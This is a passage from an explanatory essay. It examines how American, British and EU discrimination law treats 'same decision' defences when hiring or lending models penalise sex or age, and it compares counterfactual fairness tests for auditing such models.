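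Sherwyn and Heise (2010) tested jury instructions on mock juries. According to the Arizona State Law Journal's *Eighth and Final Journal Summary for Upcoming Publication of ASU Law Journal* (2010), employers fared similarly on liability whichever instruction the jury heard, but the motivating-factor instruction made awards of fees and costs significantly more likely. A later experiment on age discrimination, which Sullivan also cites, found that mock jurors favoured plaintiffs more under the mixed-motive instruction, so the instruction's effect on liability is uncertain.

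The fees sometimes exceed the damages available to the plaintiff, according to the Arizona State Law Journal's summary. An employer that proves it would have made the same decision may therefore still have to pay more in fees than it saved in damages.

Ferguson adds that group decisions create a further difficulty, because an employer with one biased member on a hiring committee can call the others to testify that they would have rejected the plaintiff anyway. An operator whose recruiters reviewed the model's scores could try the same thing, but their testimony would be less convincing if they had seen the lowered score before forming an opinion.

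### Should a same decision excuse the employer?

In 1989, Brennan argued for excusing the employer because an employer should be free to choose staff on any lawful ground. The operator in the running example is free to reject anyone who scores below 70, and a court would take that freedom away by making it hire the third woman. The court could instead declare the subtraction unlawful and order the operator to delete it, which would leave the cutoff in place. Brennan's argument therefore supports limiting the remedies but gives little reason to deny that the operator broke the law.

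Employers can also argue that the third woman would have failed under a lawful model, so back pay would leave her better off than if nobody had discriminated. That is true of her, but the operator applies the subtraction to every woman, and it changes some of their results. Suppose the model rejects 100 women, 90 of whom would have failed without the subtraction. Under the 1989 rule, the operator could defeat 90 of the 100 possible lawsuits and keep using the subtraction until one of the other ten women sued. A woman deciding whether to sue would probably not know whether she was one of the ten.

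A related worry is that holding employers liable when the result would have been the same amounts to what Sullivan calls "thought control", because it punishes them for prejudices that had no effect. The worry has some force when a manager holds a prejudice but may never have acted on it. It has very little when an operator's program subtracts 5 points from a woman's score, because the operator has then acted against her.

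Supporters of the 1991 rule stress deterrence. The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights (1990) listed "more effective deterrence" among the purposes of the earlier bill, and Congress repeated the point in its findings the next year. A rule that makes the operator liable to all 100 women gives it a much stronger reason to inspect its model than one that makes it liable to only ten. But the rule deters operators only if people sue, and the other 90 women would gain little by suing under it.

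The other argument for liability is that judging someone by her sex wrongs her whatever the result. On that view, the model wronged all three applicants equally, including the woman it accepted. The 1991 law fits this view only in part. The third woman can get a declaration that the operator wronged her, but no damages, even for distress. The second woman can recover for distress, although the model did the same thing to her score. Congress could reasonably give the second woman more because she also lost her chance at the job, but it is harder to see why the third should get no damages at all for being judged by her sex.

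Sullivan proposes a penalty that would not depend on any one person's result. Employers would pay it for leaving biased people in charge of decisions, and employees could sue to collect it on the government's behalf, as they already can when a company defrauds the government. An employer using a model would owe the penalty for the subtraction itself, whether the woman who sued had scored 60 or 73. Sullivan expects a dispute over who could bring such a case, because the Supreme Court requires a plaintiff to have suffered a concrete injury. However, the Court has allowed private citizens to bring the fraud cases on which he bases his proposal.

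## Which laws treat a same decision as a full defence, and which do not?

The 1991 rule applies only to employment, and only to race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. Outside those limits, the same facts can lead to the opposite result. *The Jurisprudence of Mixed Motives* (Verstein, 2018) gives the example of a boss who fires someone partly for absenteeism and partly out of prejudice. The boss would lose in court if the prejudice was about race, but could win if it was about age or disability.

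Some laws make the plaintiff prove that the decision would have been different without the protected attribute. A same decision defeats her claim under these laws, and the defendant does not have to prove anything. Constitutional claims for damages still follow the 1989 rule, so the government escapes liability if it proves it would have made the same decision. Under a third kind of law, a same decision leaves the defendant liable, but the plaintiff can recover less.

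### Age, retaliation, race in contracts and disability

The Age Discrimination in Employment Act of 1967 (ADEA) protects workers aged 40 and over. Jack Gross was 54 when his employer, FBL, moved him to a new post and gave many of his old duties to a woman in her early forties whom he had once supervised. The trial judge told the jury to find for Gross if age had played a part in the decision, unless FBL proved that it would have demoted him regardless of his age. The jury awarded him $46,945.

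In *Gross v. FBL Financial Services, Inc.* (2009), the Supreme Court rejected that instruction by five votes to four. The majority held that a plaintiff claiming age discrimination must prove but-for causation, and that the burden of persuasion never shifts to the employer, even if the plaintiff shows that age was one of its motives. The parties had asked only whether Gross needed direct evidence to shift the burden.

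The majority gave three reasons. First, the ADEA forbids acting "because of" age, and dictionaries define "because of" as "by reason of". Second, Congress added the motivating-factor provision to Title VII in 1991 but not to the ADEA, although it amended the ADEA in other ways in the same Act. Third, courts had found the burden-shifting rule of *Price Waterhouse* hard to apply.

The argument from 1991 explains why age plaintiffs cannot use the motivating-factor provision, but not why they should also lose the older rule of *Price Waterhouse*, which interpreted the same words, "because of", and put the burden on the employer. Congress left the burden of proving a same decision on employers in 1991, so it evidently thought courts could apply that rule despite its difficulty. Harper (2010), in *The Causation Standard in Federal Employment Law*, accused the Court of asserting "unrestrained judicial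 authority" by ignoring both its own precedent and Congress's response to it.

Lower courts had been applying the older rule to age cases for years. In *Lewis v. Young Men's Christian Association*, decided by a federal appeals court in 2000, an aerobics instructor had sued the YMCA for age discrimination and lost. When another branch later rejected her job application, she sued for retaliation. The court held that the 1991 Act did not help her, but it still expected the YMCA to show that it would have rejected her anyway. The YMCA succeeded because she had submitted a false certification and taken a personnel file without permission. Since *Gross*, a plaintiff in her position has had to prove that the employer would not have rejected her if she had not sued before.

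A but-for cause need not be the only cause, so an older applicant can still win under *Gross* if the model's age penalty dropped her score just below the cutoff, even if her weak test answers lowered it by much more.

*University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center v. Nassar* (2013) extended the but-for rule to retaliation claims under Title VII. Nassar, a doctor of Egyptian origin, resigned from a university post and complained that a supervisor had discriminated against him. The university then got an affiliated hospital to withdraw its job offer to him. The Supreme Court, again by five votes to four, reasoned that the 1991 provision lists five characteristics but not retaliation. Nassar therefore had to prove that he would have got the job if the university had not wanted to retaliate.

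Under Title VII, a same decision now defeats a retaliation claim but not a sex discrimination claim, and one applicant can have both. Suppose a manager puts a "do not rehire" flag on a worker's file after she complains of sexism. She applies again, and a model deducts points for the flag and for being a woman. If she would have failed with neither deduction, her retaliation claim fails, but the operator is still liable for using her sex.

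Section 1981, a law from 1866, gives everyone the same right to make contracts "as is enjoyed by white citizens". It covers employment as well as commerce and has no cap on damages. Byron Allen, a Black entrepreneur, used it to sue Comcast for billions of dollars after the cable company refused to carry his seven television networks. An appeals court let the case go ahead because race had plausibly played "some role" in the refusal.

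In *Comcast Corp. v. National Assn. of African American-Owned Media* (2020), the Supreme Court rejected that test without dissent. The Court thought the words "same right" pointed to a counterfactual question: "what would have happened if the plaintiff had been white?" The plaintiff must prove that the outcome would have been different. She must also allege facts that make this plausible at the start of the case, or the judge can dismiss it. This is a serious obstacle for someone rejected by a model she has never seen.

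The Supreme Court left open whether section 1981 protects only the outcome of a negotiation or also the process that leads to it. That question could matter more for models than the causal standard. Suppose a model subtracts 5 points from every Black applicant's score. If the law protects the process, the subtraction itself denies an applicant the same right as a white citizen, and race is a but-for cause of the subtraction. Proof that she would have failed anyway would not rebut that claim. Justice Ginsburg, who wrote separately, thought the law did protect the process.

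Courts mostly apply *Gross* to disability claims. Harper predicted in 2010 that the Supreme Court would read the Americans with Disabilities Act to require but-for causation. The Court has not ruled on this, but most federal appeals courts that have ruled since then read the Act that way. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, has applied a motivating-factor test to disability claims even since *Gross*.

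### Constitutional claims against the government

The Constitution's guarantee of equal protection binds public bodies, such as a city hiring police officers or a state university selecting students. The defendant must prove that it would have made the same decision without considering the protected attribute, but if it does, it can escape liability altogether.

This rule appears in footnote 21 of the Supreme Court's decision in *Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corp.* (1977). A village near Chicago had refused to rezone land for a racially mixed housing project, and the developer failed to prove that race was a motivating factor. If the developer had proved it, the burden would have shifted to the village to establish that it would have made the same decision without the unlawful purpose. Had the village done so, the developer could no longer "fairly" have blamed its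 injury on discrimination, and a court would have had no reason to interfere.

In *Texas v. Lesage* (1999), the Supreme Court applied the same reasoning to an individual applicant. Lesage, a white immigrant from Africa, applied to a doctoral programme in counselling psychology at the University of Texas. The university received 223 applications, offered about 20 places and considered race at some stage. It rejected Lesage early, while cutting the pool to 40.

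In court the university pointed out that 73 applicants had both higher grades and higher test scores than Lesage. Those figures alone could not settle the matter, because the university also considered other factors when selecting students. One of the two members of the admissions committee also stated under oath that Lesage's personal statement showed a superficial interest in the field and that his letters of recommendation were weak.

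The appeals court thought all this irrelevant, because Lesage had been unable to compete on an equal footing. The Supreme Court disagreed about damages, holding that a plaintiff has no injury the law will compensate if it is undisputed that the government would have made the same decision anyway. But it said that a plaintiff who asks a court to stop a continuing programme does not have to show that he would have won a place, because his injury is the unequal competition.

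A city that used the 5-point subtraction could therefore defeat the third woman's constitutional claim for damages. She could still ask a court to stop the city from using the subtraction if she was in a position to apply again. This exception is much more important for models than for a single committee decision, because a model in daily use is a continuing programme. The full defence is most useful to a public body that has already withdrawn its model. Lesage seemed to have dropped his request for an order against the university, which said that nobody alleged the department still used race.

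### Laws that reduce only the remedy

*Gross* applies to private employers and state and local governments. A separate provision of the ADEA requires the federal government to make personnel decisions "free from any discrimination based on age". Noris Babb, a pharmacist at a veterans' hospital, sued under it over lost training opportunities and other decisions.

The Supreme Court's *Babb v. Wilkie* (2020) explained the provision with an example much like the case of the three applicants. An employer scores two candidates for promotion on lawful factors, then takes 5 points off anyone over 40. A 35-year-old scores 90, and a 55-year-old scores 85, which the deduction reduces to 80. The younger candidate gets the promotion, as he would have without the deduction. The Court held that the employer has still broken the law, because it treated the older candidate worse because of age while making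 the decision.

*Gross* requires age to be a but-for cause of the final decision, while *Babb* requires only that it be a but-for cause of worse treatment, such as the loss of 5 points. A rule that subtracts points for age will nearly always meet the *Babb* test, whatever the applicant's final score.

The older candidate in the example can ask a court to stop the deductions, but she cannot get the promotion, back pay or damages unless she shows that age changed the result. The Supreme Court put the burden of proof on her, whereas the 1991 rule for Title VII puts it on the employer. Dissenting in *Babb v. Wilkie*, Justice Thomas objected that no statute sets out this division between liability and remedies, and that the majority had relied mainly on *Lesage*. He had a point about the text, but *Lesage* had also treated unequal competition as an injury a court could stop, so the idea was not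 new.

The California Supreme Court created a similar division under the state's employment discrimination law in *Harris v. City of Santa Monica* (2013). The city fired Wynona Harris, a bus driver, shortly after she told her supervisor that she was pregnant. She had also had two accidents that the city considered preventable. A jury awarded her about $178,000, but the trial judge had refused to tell the jurors what to do if they found that the city would have fired her anyway.

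The court held that Harris had to show that discrimination was a substantial motivating factor, not just a motivating one. If the city then proved that it would have fired her at that time for her performance alone, she could not get damages, back pay or her job back. She could still get a declaration or an injunction, and perhaps her lawyers' fees. The court thought a complete defence would make the law less effective at preventing discrimination, but that damages would be a windfall if she would have lost the job anyway. The same California statute covers age and disability, so employers there face one rule for all these claims, whereas federal law has several.

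British law also separates liability from loss. In *Nagarajan v London Regional Transport* (1999), a man who had brought race discrimination claims against London's transport companies applied for another job with one of them. The interviewers gave him an implausibly low mark for how well he expressed himself. The House of Lords, then the highest court, held that he could win if his earlier claims had a "significant influence" on the outcome, even if the interviewers did not realise it. An appeal court later explained that "significant" means more than trivial. A deduction of 5 points from a score out of 100 would probably qualify.

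What would have happened without discrimination also matters when a tribunal works out compensation. Abbey National, a bank, had to cut one of two posts and dismissed Balbinder Chagger, who was of Indian origin. An employment tribunal found race discrimination and awarded him about £2.8 million. In *Abbey National v Chagger* (2009), the Court of Appeal held that the tribunal should have reduced his award for lost earnings to reflect the chance that the bank would have dismissed him even without discriminating.

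A British tribunal can therefore reduce an award by a percentage, whereas an American court applying the 1991 rule must award all or nothing. Suppose an applicant lost £20,000 in earnings and there was a 60% chance that the employer would have rejected her anyway. A British tribunal could award her 40% of the loss, or £8,000. An American employer that proved the same 60% chance would meet the preponderance standard and owe nothing for the loss. If the employer could prove only a 40% chance, it would owe £20,000 under the American rule and £12,000 under the British one.

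The difference matters when the score goes to a recruiter who might or might not have followed it, but not when a fixed formula makes the decision alone, because rerunning the formula shows for certain whether the applicant would have passed.

The European Union's Court of Justice reached a comparable position in *Draehmpaehl v Urania Immobilienservice* (1997). A German company advertised for a female assistant and did not reply to an application from Nils Draehmpaehl. German law limited his compensation to three months' salary. The Court accepted that limit for applicants who would not have got the job even without discrimination, because the successful candidate was better qualified, but rejected it for those who would otherwise have been hired. The employer has to prove that an applicant would have been rejected anyway, because it holds all the applications.

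Germany still caps compensation for indignity at three months' pay for applicants who would not have been hired even without discrimination. The EU's 2006 directive on sex equality at work lets member states cap compensation only where the employer can prove that the applicant's only loss was the refusal to consider their application.

Under these rules, as under the 1991 Act, an employer can wrong an applicant without changing the result. Courts use the counterfactual to measure what she lost, not to decide whether the employer broke the law. The third woman in the running example gets no money for herself under Title VII, but a British tribunal could compensate her for injured feelings, including the distress of being judged by her sex, and a German court could award her up to three months' pay.

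### Housing and credit

The American rules are less settled for landlords and lenders. The Fair Housing Act bans refusing to sell or rent a home "because of" race, sex and several other characteristics. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate "on the basis of" characteristics that include race, sex and age. Neither act has anything like the 1991 provisions, and the Supreme Court has not decided how either applies to decisions made with mixed motives.

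In housing cases, lower courts have often asked only whether the protected attribute was a motivating or significant factor, the approach they knew from Title VII. Some have then let the defendant prove that it would have made the same decision anyway, as the Supreme Court allowed under Title VII in 1989. Courts have decided far fewer mixed-motive cases in lending.

The Supreme Court's recent cases point towards a stricter rule for plaintiffs. In *Gross*, the Court read "because of" to require but-for causation and quoted an earlier decision that gave "based on" the same meaning. In *Comcast*, it also relied on section 1982, which guarantees equal rights to buy and rent property and which it reads the same way as section 1981. A Black buyer who sued under section 1982 would therefore almost certainly have to prove that race changed the result. A landlord or lender can argue that the newer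 statutes should be read the same way. Plaintiffs can reply that, under *Babb*, courts must ask what the attribute has to be a cause of, and that the housing law also covers rental terms.

A same decision is also harder to show when a model sets a price instead of accepting or rejecting people. If a lender uses a score to set interest rates, and each lost point raises the rate slightly, a borrower who loses 5 points because of her sex pays a higher rate whatever her starting score. The defence can work only if the lender charges a single rate within each band of scores and the lost points leave her in the same band.

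### The rules side by side

The table shows the law in December 2026. "Liable" means the defendant has broken the law even if it would have made the same decision.

| Law | Causal standard for liability | Who proves what would have happened? | Effect of a same decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADEA, private, state and local employers | But-for cause of the decision | Plaintiff | Claim fails |
| Title VII, retaliation | But-for cause of the decision | Plaintiff | Claim fails |
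| Section 1981, race in contracts | But-for cause of the injury | Plaintiff | Claim fails if only the outcome counts |
| Americans with Disabilities Act | But-for cause in most appeals courts | Plaintiff in those courts | Claim fails in those courts |
| Constitution, damages for a single decision | Motivating factor | Government | Claim fails |
| Title VII, race, colour, religion, sex or national origin | Motivating factor | Employer | Liable, but no damages, back pay or job |
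| ADEA, federal government | Any part in the decision | Plaintiff who wants damages or the job | Liable, but only forward-looking remedies |
| California employment law | Substantial motivating factor | Employer | Liable, but no damages, back pay or job |
| Britain | Significant influence | Tribunal estimates the chance | Liable, but less or no compensation for the lost job |
| EU, sex discrimination in hiring | Less favourable treatment because of sex | Employer | Liable, but national law may cap compensation |
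| Fair Housing Act and Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Unsettled | Unsettled | Unsettled |

### One applicant, two claims

A private American employer uses a model that subtracts 5 points from women and another 5 from anyone over 40. The cutoff is 70. Two women, both aged 60, apply and fail, and the employer reruns the model with each subtraction removed.

| Version of the model | First woman's score | Second woman's score |
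|---|---|---|
| As used | 52 | 62 |
| Without the subtraction for sex | 57 | 67 |
| Without the subtraction for age | 57 | 67 |
| Without either | 62 | 72 |

The first woman would have failed under every version. She can still win her sex claim under Title VII, because her sex was a motivating factor, and the court can order the employer to remove the subtraction for sex. Although the model treated her age and sex in exactly the same way, her age claim fails under *Gross*, so the court would have no basis in her case for ordering the employer to remove the subtraction for age.

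The gap widens if nobody can rerun the model. Suppose the employer has overwritten the version it used and the remaining evidence is evenly balanced. The employer has then failed to prove a same decision, so the first woman can seek full remedies for sex discrimination. But she has failed to prove that her age changed the result, so she gets nothing for age discrimination.

She would do better against other employers. If a federal agency had used the model, *Babb* would let her ask a court to stop the subtraction for age. In California, she could win both claims under state law if the subtractions were substantial factors in the decision, but she would not receive damages. A British tribunal could also uphold both claims and compensate her for injured feelings. However, British employers can sometimes justify direct age discrimination as a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim, though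 they have no such general defence for direct sex discrimination.

The second woman would have passed without the two subtractions, but removing either one alone leaves her at 67. If a court removes one subtraction at a time, neither her sex nor her age is a but-for cause of her rejection, even though the two together plainly caused it.

Her sex claim should survive this. The employer can argue only that, without the subtraction for sex, she would still have failed because of the subtraction for age. The Ninth Circuit's verdict form requires a lawful reason, as Brennan's opinion did, and an age penalty is not one. Her age claim is weaker because she has to prove but-for causation herself. She would need to persuade the court to compare her result with a lawful model's result, not with the result of the same model minus one unlawful rule. That seems the fairer comparison, since otherwise an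 employer could defeat a claim by discriminating on a second ground. But the Supreme Court has not decided a case like hers.

### Attempts to align the statutes

Within months of the *Gross* decision, members of Congress introduced bills to reverse it. The House passed one in January 2020 and another, the *Protecting Older Workers Against Discrimination Act of 2021*, in June 2021. The House Republican Cloakroom recorded the second vote as 247 to 178, with 29 Republicans in favour and 172 against. The House also rejected, by 243 votes to 182, an amendment that would have left mixed-motive retaliation claims out of the 2021 bill. That bill then died in a Senate committee, according to LegiScan.

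The latest version is the *Protecting Older Workers Against Discrimination Act of 2025*, which members of both parties introduced in both chambers of the U.S. Congress. It would extend the motivating-factor rule to age, disability and retaliation, and it copies the 1991 limit on remedies almost word for word. If it passed, the first woman's two claims would have the same result.

The bill would go further than restoring the pre-2009 standard, which is how the sponsors' announcement describes it (House Committee on Education and Workforce Democrats, *Bipartisan, Bicameral Bill Reintroduced to Protect Older Workers from Age Discrimination*, 2025). In *Lewis*, the YMCA escaped liability in 2000 by showing that it would have made the same decision anyway, and the bill would remove that complete defence. The bill would also help federal workers who seek damages for age discrimination. Under *Babb*,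 these workers must prove that age changed the result, but the bill would require their employer to prove that it would have made the same decision anyway.

Harper had advised Congress not to copy the 1991 provisions, because lower courts had interpreted them narrowly and often kept motivating-factor claims from juries. The House Rules Committee's *Text of H.R. 1230, Protecting Older Workers Against Discrimination Act* (2020) tried to address part of this concern by stating that plaintiffs could rely on any admissible evidence and did not have to prove that age was the sole cause. The 2025 bill leaves out those sentences, so its supporters would be relying on courts to be more receptive to these claims than they were after 1991.

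The House bill was referred to committee on the day it was introduced and had not moved by late August 2026, according to LegiScan. It will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

A more radical proposal, the *Economic Inclusion Civil Rights Act of 2023*, would have removed the defence for race claims. Eight senators introduced it in the U.S. Congress to overturn *Comcast*. It would have rewritten section 1981 to cover contracts, credit, insurance and property, and a plaintiff would have needed to show only that race was a motivating factor. The bill did not include the 1991 limit on remedies, so a lender that proved it would have refused the loan anyway could still have been sued for damages. It lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

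## What does each counterfactual test of a model actually ask?

Under nearly all of these laws, a court has to decide what would have happened without the protected attribute. To test this on a model, an expert could rerun it with a female applicant's sex changed, train a new model without data on anyone's sex, or work out how her whole application would have looked if she had been a man. Researchers have written formulas for each approach, and these formulas can produce opposite results for the same woman.

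Suppose a model scores applicants on experience alone. Each starts with 40 points and gets 5 more for every year of experience. The cutoff is 70, so an applicant needs six years. A man's years of experience equal U, which represents the combined effect of everything except sex that shaped an applicant's career. A woman's equal U minus 3, perhaps because women in this field took time out to raise children or because employers were slower to hire them. Nobody observes U directly. A woman with a U of 8 has five years of experience, so she scores 65 and the model rejects her.

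### Swapping the attribute

The attribute-swap test reruns the model with only the protected attribute, or a signal of it, changed. Let s(x, a) be the score of an applicant with attribute a and other inputs x, and let a′ be another value of the attribute. The test computes the change in score:

Δ = s(x, a) − s(x, a′)

It then checks whether both scores fall on the same side of the cutoff. In the earlier example of the three applicants, the model took 5 points off every woman's score. The third woman scored 55 and would have scored 60 as a man, so her Δ is −5, but both scores are below 70.

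The woman with five years of experience gets a Δ of zero because her model has no input for sex to swap, so her score stays at 65. Her sex may still have affected the score, because experience can be a proxy for it. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) points out that several inputs can also act together as a proxy.

An auditor can swap the proxies too, but first has to decide which inputs are proxies. The method in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* sorts inputs into merit and proxies, and resets only the proxies. If the auditor classifies experience as merit, as most employers would, this woman's score stays at 65. The paper acknowledges that the method misses any proxy the auditor fails to list. In the paper, correcting the flagged decisions narrowed the gap between groups but did not close it, because the merit inputs were also correlated with the protected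 attributes.

### Retraining without the attribute

The retraining test starts earlier, with the data. An expert deletes the protected attribute from the training data, trains a new model in the same way and compares its decisions with the old model's. If T is the training procedure, D the original data and D₋ the data without the attribute, the comparison is between two models:

f = T(D) and g = T(D₋)

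The test compares the decisions that f(x, a) and g(x) lead to. They are the same for the woman with five years of experience, because the model that scored her never had sex as an input. Apart from any randomness in training, the new model is the same as the old one, so she scores 65 again.

If the old model did use sex, retraining can give a different answer from swapping, because the training procedure may make up for the missing attribute by giving more weight to inputs that carry the same information. *Fairway* (2020) removed the protected attributes from five datasets and concluded that bias remains without them. Its example is a model that had no data on race but inferred it from postcodes.

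*Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning* (2022) suggests a useful addition to the test, which is to measure each input's influence before and after a model is trained to be fairer. On data about reoffending and income, it found that several training methods meant to make models fairer changed the influence of the inputs most closely correlated with race or sex. It counts this change as indirect discrimination that the training introduced.

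The second of the three earlier applicants shows why this matters for a same-decision defence. She scored 73 before the model took off 5 points for her sex, leaving her with 68. The swap test puts her back at 73, above the cutoff. Suppose the retrained model instead takes off 4 points for a career gap that the old model ignored. She then scores 69, below the cutoff, and the operator can say that a model that did not use sex would have rejected her too.

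That argument should fail under Brennan's opinion in *Price Waterhouse*, because the operator did not count the career gap against her when it rejected her. The new model may also give weight to the gap only because it is a proxy for her sex.

### Counterfactual fairness

Swapping and retraining both leave the applicant's five years of experience as they are. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, proposed a test that lets them change. A prediction is counterfactually fair to someone if it would have been the same had her protected attribute been different, with the attribute's effects on her other characteristics carried through. In symbols:

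P(Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

Here Ŷ is the model's prediction, A is the protected attribute and X is everything else known about the person. Both sides start from the same person, with characteristics x and attribute a. The left side gives the chance of prediction y with her attribute as it is, and the right side gives the chance had it been a′ instead. The two must match for every possible prediction and every value of the attribute.

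The calculation needs a causal model, which is a set of equations for how each fact about a person depends on other facts and on her unobserved background. The example has one equation for experience and one for the score. The test then takes three steps:

1. **Abduction** infers the unobserved background from the facts. A woman with five years of experience must have a U of 8.
2. **Action** changes the attribute. Her sex becomes male, while U stays at 8.
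3. **Prediction** recomputes everything that depends on the attribute. She now has eight years of experience and scores 80.

The model would have accepted her with 80 points, so it is not counterfactually fair to her, even though it never used her sex. With real data, the first step usually gives a range of possible values for U, so the formula compares probabilities.

Kusner and colleagues tested counterfactual fairness on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. To predict first-year grades, they assumed that race, sex and an unobserved quality they called knowledge all affected students' earlier grades and admission test scores. The counterfactually fair model, which relied only on inferred knowledge, was the least accurate. Its typical error was 0.929, compared with 0.894 for a model without race and sex and 0.873 for one that used every input. When the researchers changed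 students' race, the other two models' predictions shifted. Changing sex made little difference, because sex had little effect on grades and test scores in their equations. The check assumed that these equations were correct.

A model can also use a protected attribute and still be counterfactually fair. For example, aggressive drivers might prefer red cars, and so might drivers of a certain race, even though they are no more aggressive than anyone else. An insurer that looks only at the colour of the car would overcharge drivers of that race. If it also knew each driver's race, it could remove the part of the preference that comes from race and charge only for aggression.

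The hiring model could do something similar by adding three years to every woman's experience. The woman with five years would then score 80, the same as she would as a man with eight years, so the adjusted model is counterfactually fair. But it fails the swap test because it uses sex, and changing only hers would lower her score to 65. The original model passes the swap test but is not counterfactually fair.

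### Path-specific tests

Counterfactual fairness counts every effect of the attribute against the model, which can seem too harsh. In the 1970s, the University of California, Berkeley rejected women more often than men, partly because women more often applied to departments that rejected most applicants. Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, do not consider an effect through the choice of department unfair, so they change the attribute only along the causal paths that someone has judged unfair.

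Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, write the condition in terms of decisions:

E[D(Π, a′) | W] = E[D | W]

D is 1 for an acceptance and 0 for a rejection, so its average, E, is the chance of acceptance. Π is the set of unfair routes, and D(Π, a′) is the decision a person would get if the attribute changed to a′ along those routes only. W is whatever the test takes as known about that person. If Π contains every route and W contains everything observed, the test is the same as counterfactual fairness for decisions.

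In the example, sex affects the score only through experience. If that route is fair, the woman keeps her five years of experience and her score of 65. If it is unfair, she is treated as having eight years and scores 80. Chiappa and Gillam's method arrives at 80 by multiplying the effects along the route. Being a woman lowers experience by three years, and each year adds 5 points, so the unfair effect is −15. Removing that effect raises her score from 65 to 80 and preserves the rest of the information in her experience.

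The routes may be harder to separate than this. Suppose two of the missing years came from parental leave, which a court considers fair, and one from employers that would not hire women for junior posts. Restoring the one unfair year gives her six years and exactly 70 points, which is enough. The result therefore depends on a moral or legal judgement made before running the test.

Yu, Park and Moon (2026), in *PopResume*, make that judgement for résumés by treating education and work experience as legitimate qualifications, and names and addresses as proxies. The woman stays at 65 under that division. The paper notes that the right division depends on the legal and social setting.

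A qualification can look legitimate and still pass on earlier discrimination. *Learning from Discriminatory Training Data* (2019) cites the Jim Crow laws, which made voting depend on literacy when ethnic minorities had limited access to education. Treating literacy as a fair basis for voting rights would have hidden the discrimination.

Many path-specific audits also report averages. *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints* (2024), for instance, defines the unfair effect as an average over everyone. Kusner and colleagues warn that this kind of average can be zero even when a model strongly favours half the people and strongly harms the other half. So an operator that shows a zero average has not shown what would have happened to the woman suing it.

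### Which legal question does each test answer?

The table gives the results for the woman with five years of experience.

| Test | What changes | Her score | Result | Legal question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute swap | Sex as an input | 65 | Rejected | Did the model use her sex, and did that change the decision? |
| Retraining | The training data and the model | 65 | Rejected | How would a model built without sex treat her? |
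| Counterfactual fairness | Sex and everything it affects | 80 | Accepted | Did any effect of her sex, inside or outside the model, cost her the job? |
| Path-specific, experience fair | Sex, but not experience | 65 | Rejected | Did her sex matter apart from its effect on experience? |
| Path-specific, experience unfair | Sex and experience | 80 | Accepted | Did an effect of sex that the law should not allow cost her the job? |

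The swap test fits a disparate treatment claim most closely, because it follows the instruction in *Bostock* to change one thing at a time. If the score changes when only sex changes, that suggests sex played a part in the decision, as a plaintiff must show under the motivating-factor rule. If the decision stays the same, that supports the employer's same-decision defence.

A protected attribute can affect a person's score without changing the decision, as it did for the woman whose score moved from 55 to 60. An operator that reports only how many decisions changed would omit that 5-point difference, even though it could establish that the operator broke the law.

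The opposite mistake is to infer from a large effect on the score that the decision changed. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* tested whether the share of each score that came from protected inputs could identify changed decisions. On census data, this measure scored 0.265, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, because it ignored how close each person was to the cutoff. The size of the score change when the model was rerun scored 0.963, but the comparison slightly favours this second measure because the paper used the same rerun to define which decisions had changed.

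Under counterfactual fairness, a person's sex can also change her score without changing the decision. A woman with a U of 5 has two years of experience and scores 50. As a man she would have had five years and scored 65, so the effects of her sex lowered her score by 15 points, but she would have failed either way. The decision changes only for women whose U is at least 6 and less than 9.

It is less clear that counterfactual fairness addresses the legal question in disparate treatment cases. In *Mutatis Mutandis*, Álvarez and Ruggieri (2024) discuss this as a choice of comparator, the person with whom a court compares the claimant. In their example, a university denied Clara tenure because she had published only 12 papers. It also denied tenure to Mike, who had 12, but granted it to Vincent, who had 18. If motherhood reduced Clara's output by about six papers, Vincent may be the better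 comparator. They present this as an alternative to the usual comparison, not as a replacement for it.

In an American disparate treatment case, Mike would usually be the right comparator. An employer that demands six years of experience from everyone has not treated a woman worse because of her sex, even if sexism elsewhere explains why she has only five. Her complaint would be of disparate impact. Nilforoshan and colleagues say that limiting the effects of protected attributes on decisions can be seen as codifying the legal notion of disparate treatment. That is convincing when a model uses sex directly, but less so when sex affects only applicants' experience. The case would change if the operator had itself caused the shortfall, for example by refusing women the junior posts where they could have gained experience.

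According to *The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination* (2022), courts have sometimes asked whether a person would have made the same decision without using AI. This counterfactual removes the whole model instead of the protected attribute. A recruiter might well have rejected the same woman without the model, but that would not show how the model would have scored her without regard to her sex.

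### Who chooses the causal model?

The score of 80 depends on the assumption that anyone would lose exactly three years by being a woman. Kusner and colleagues admit that such assumptions generally can't be fully tested, because infinitely many sets of equations can fit the same data.

A small example shows the problem. Suppose half the men in a field have eight years of experience and half have five, while half the women have five and half have two. There are at least two explanations:

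| A woman's actual experience | As a man, if every woman lost three years | As a man, if some women lost six years and others none |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 8 years, score 80 | 5 years, score 65 |
| 2 years | 5 years, score 65 | 8 years, score 80 |

Both explanations give an average loss of three years and produce the same records. Even an experiment that could assign sex at random would not distinguish them, because each person would still have only one career. Yet the woman with five years would have got the job under the first explanation but not the second.

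Kusner and colleagues reply that causal models are provisional and should change when new data contradict them. A cautious developer can limit the inputs to facts that the protected attribute does not affect, though there may be few of these. They also mention requiring a model to be approximately fair under several rival sets of equations at once.

Álvarez and Ruggieri reply more broadly that choosing any comparator, including Mike, already involves a view about how sex shapes a career, so it is better to state that view openly. They are right that holding experience fixed is a choice. But once a court has made that choice, anyone with access to the model can compute the answer by running it again. The causal test leaves the parties arguing over equations that no evidence can settle, which is a serious problem for whoever has the burden of persuasion. Some critics go further and question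 whether it makes sense to imagine changing a person's race or sex at all.

### Is counterfactual fairness too strict?

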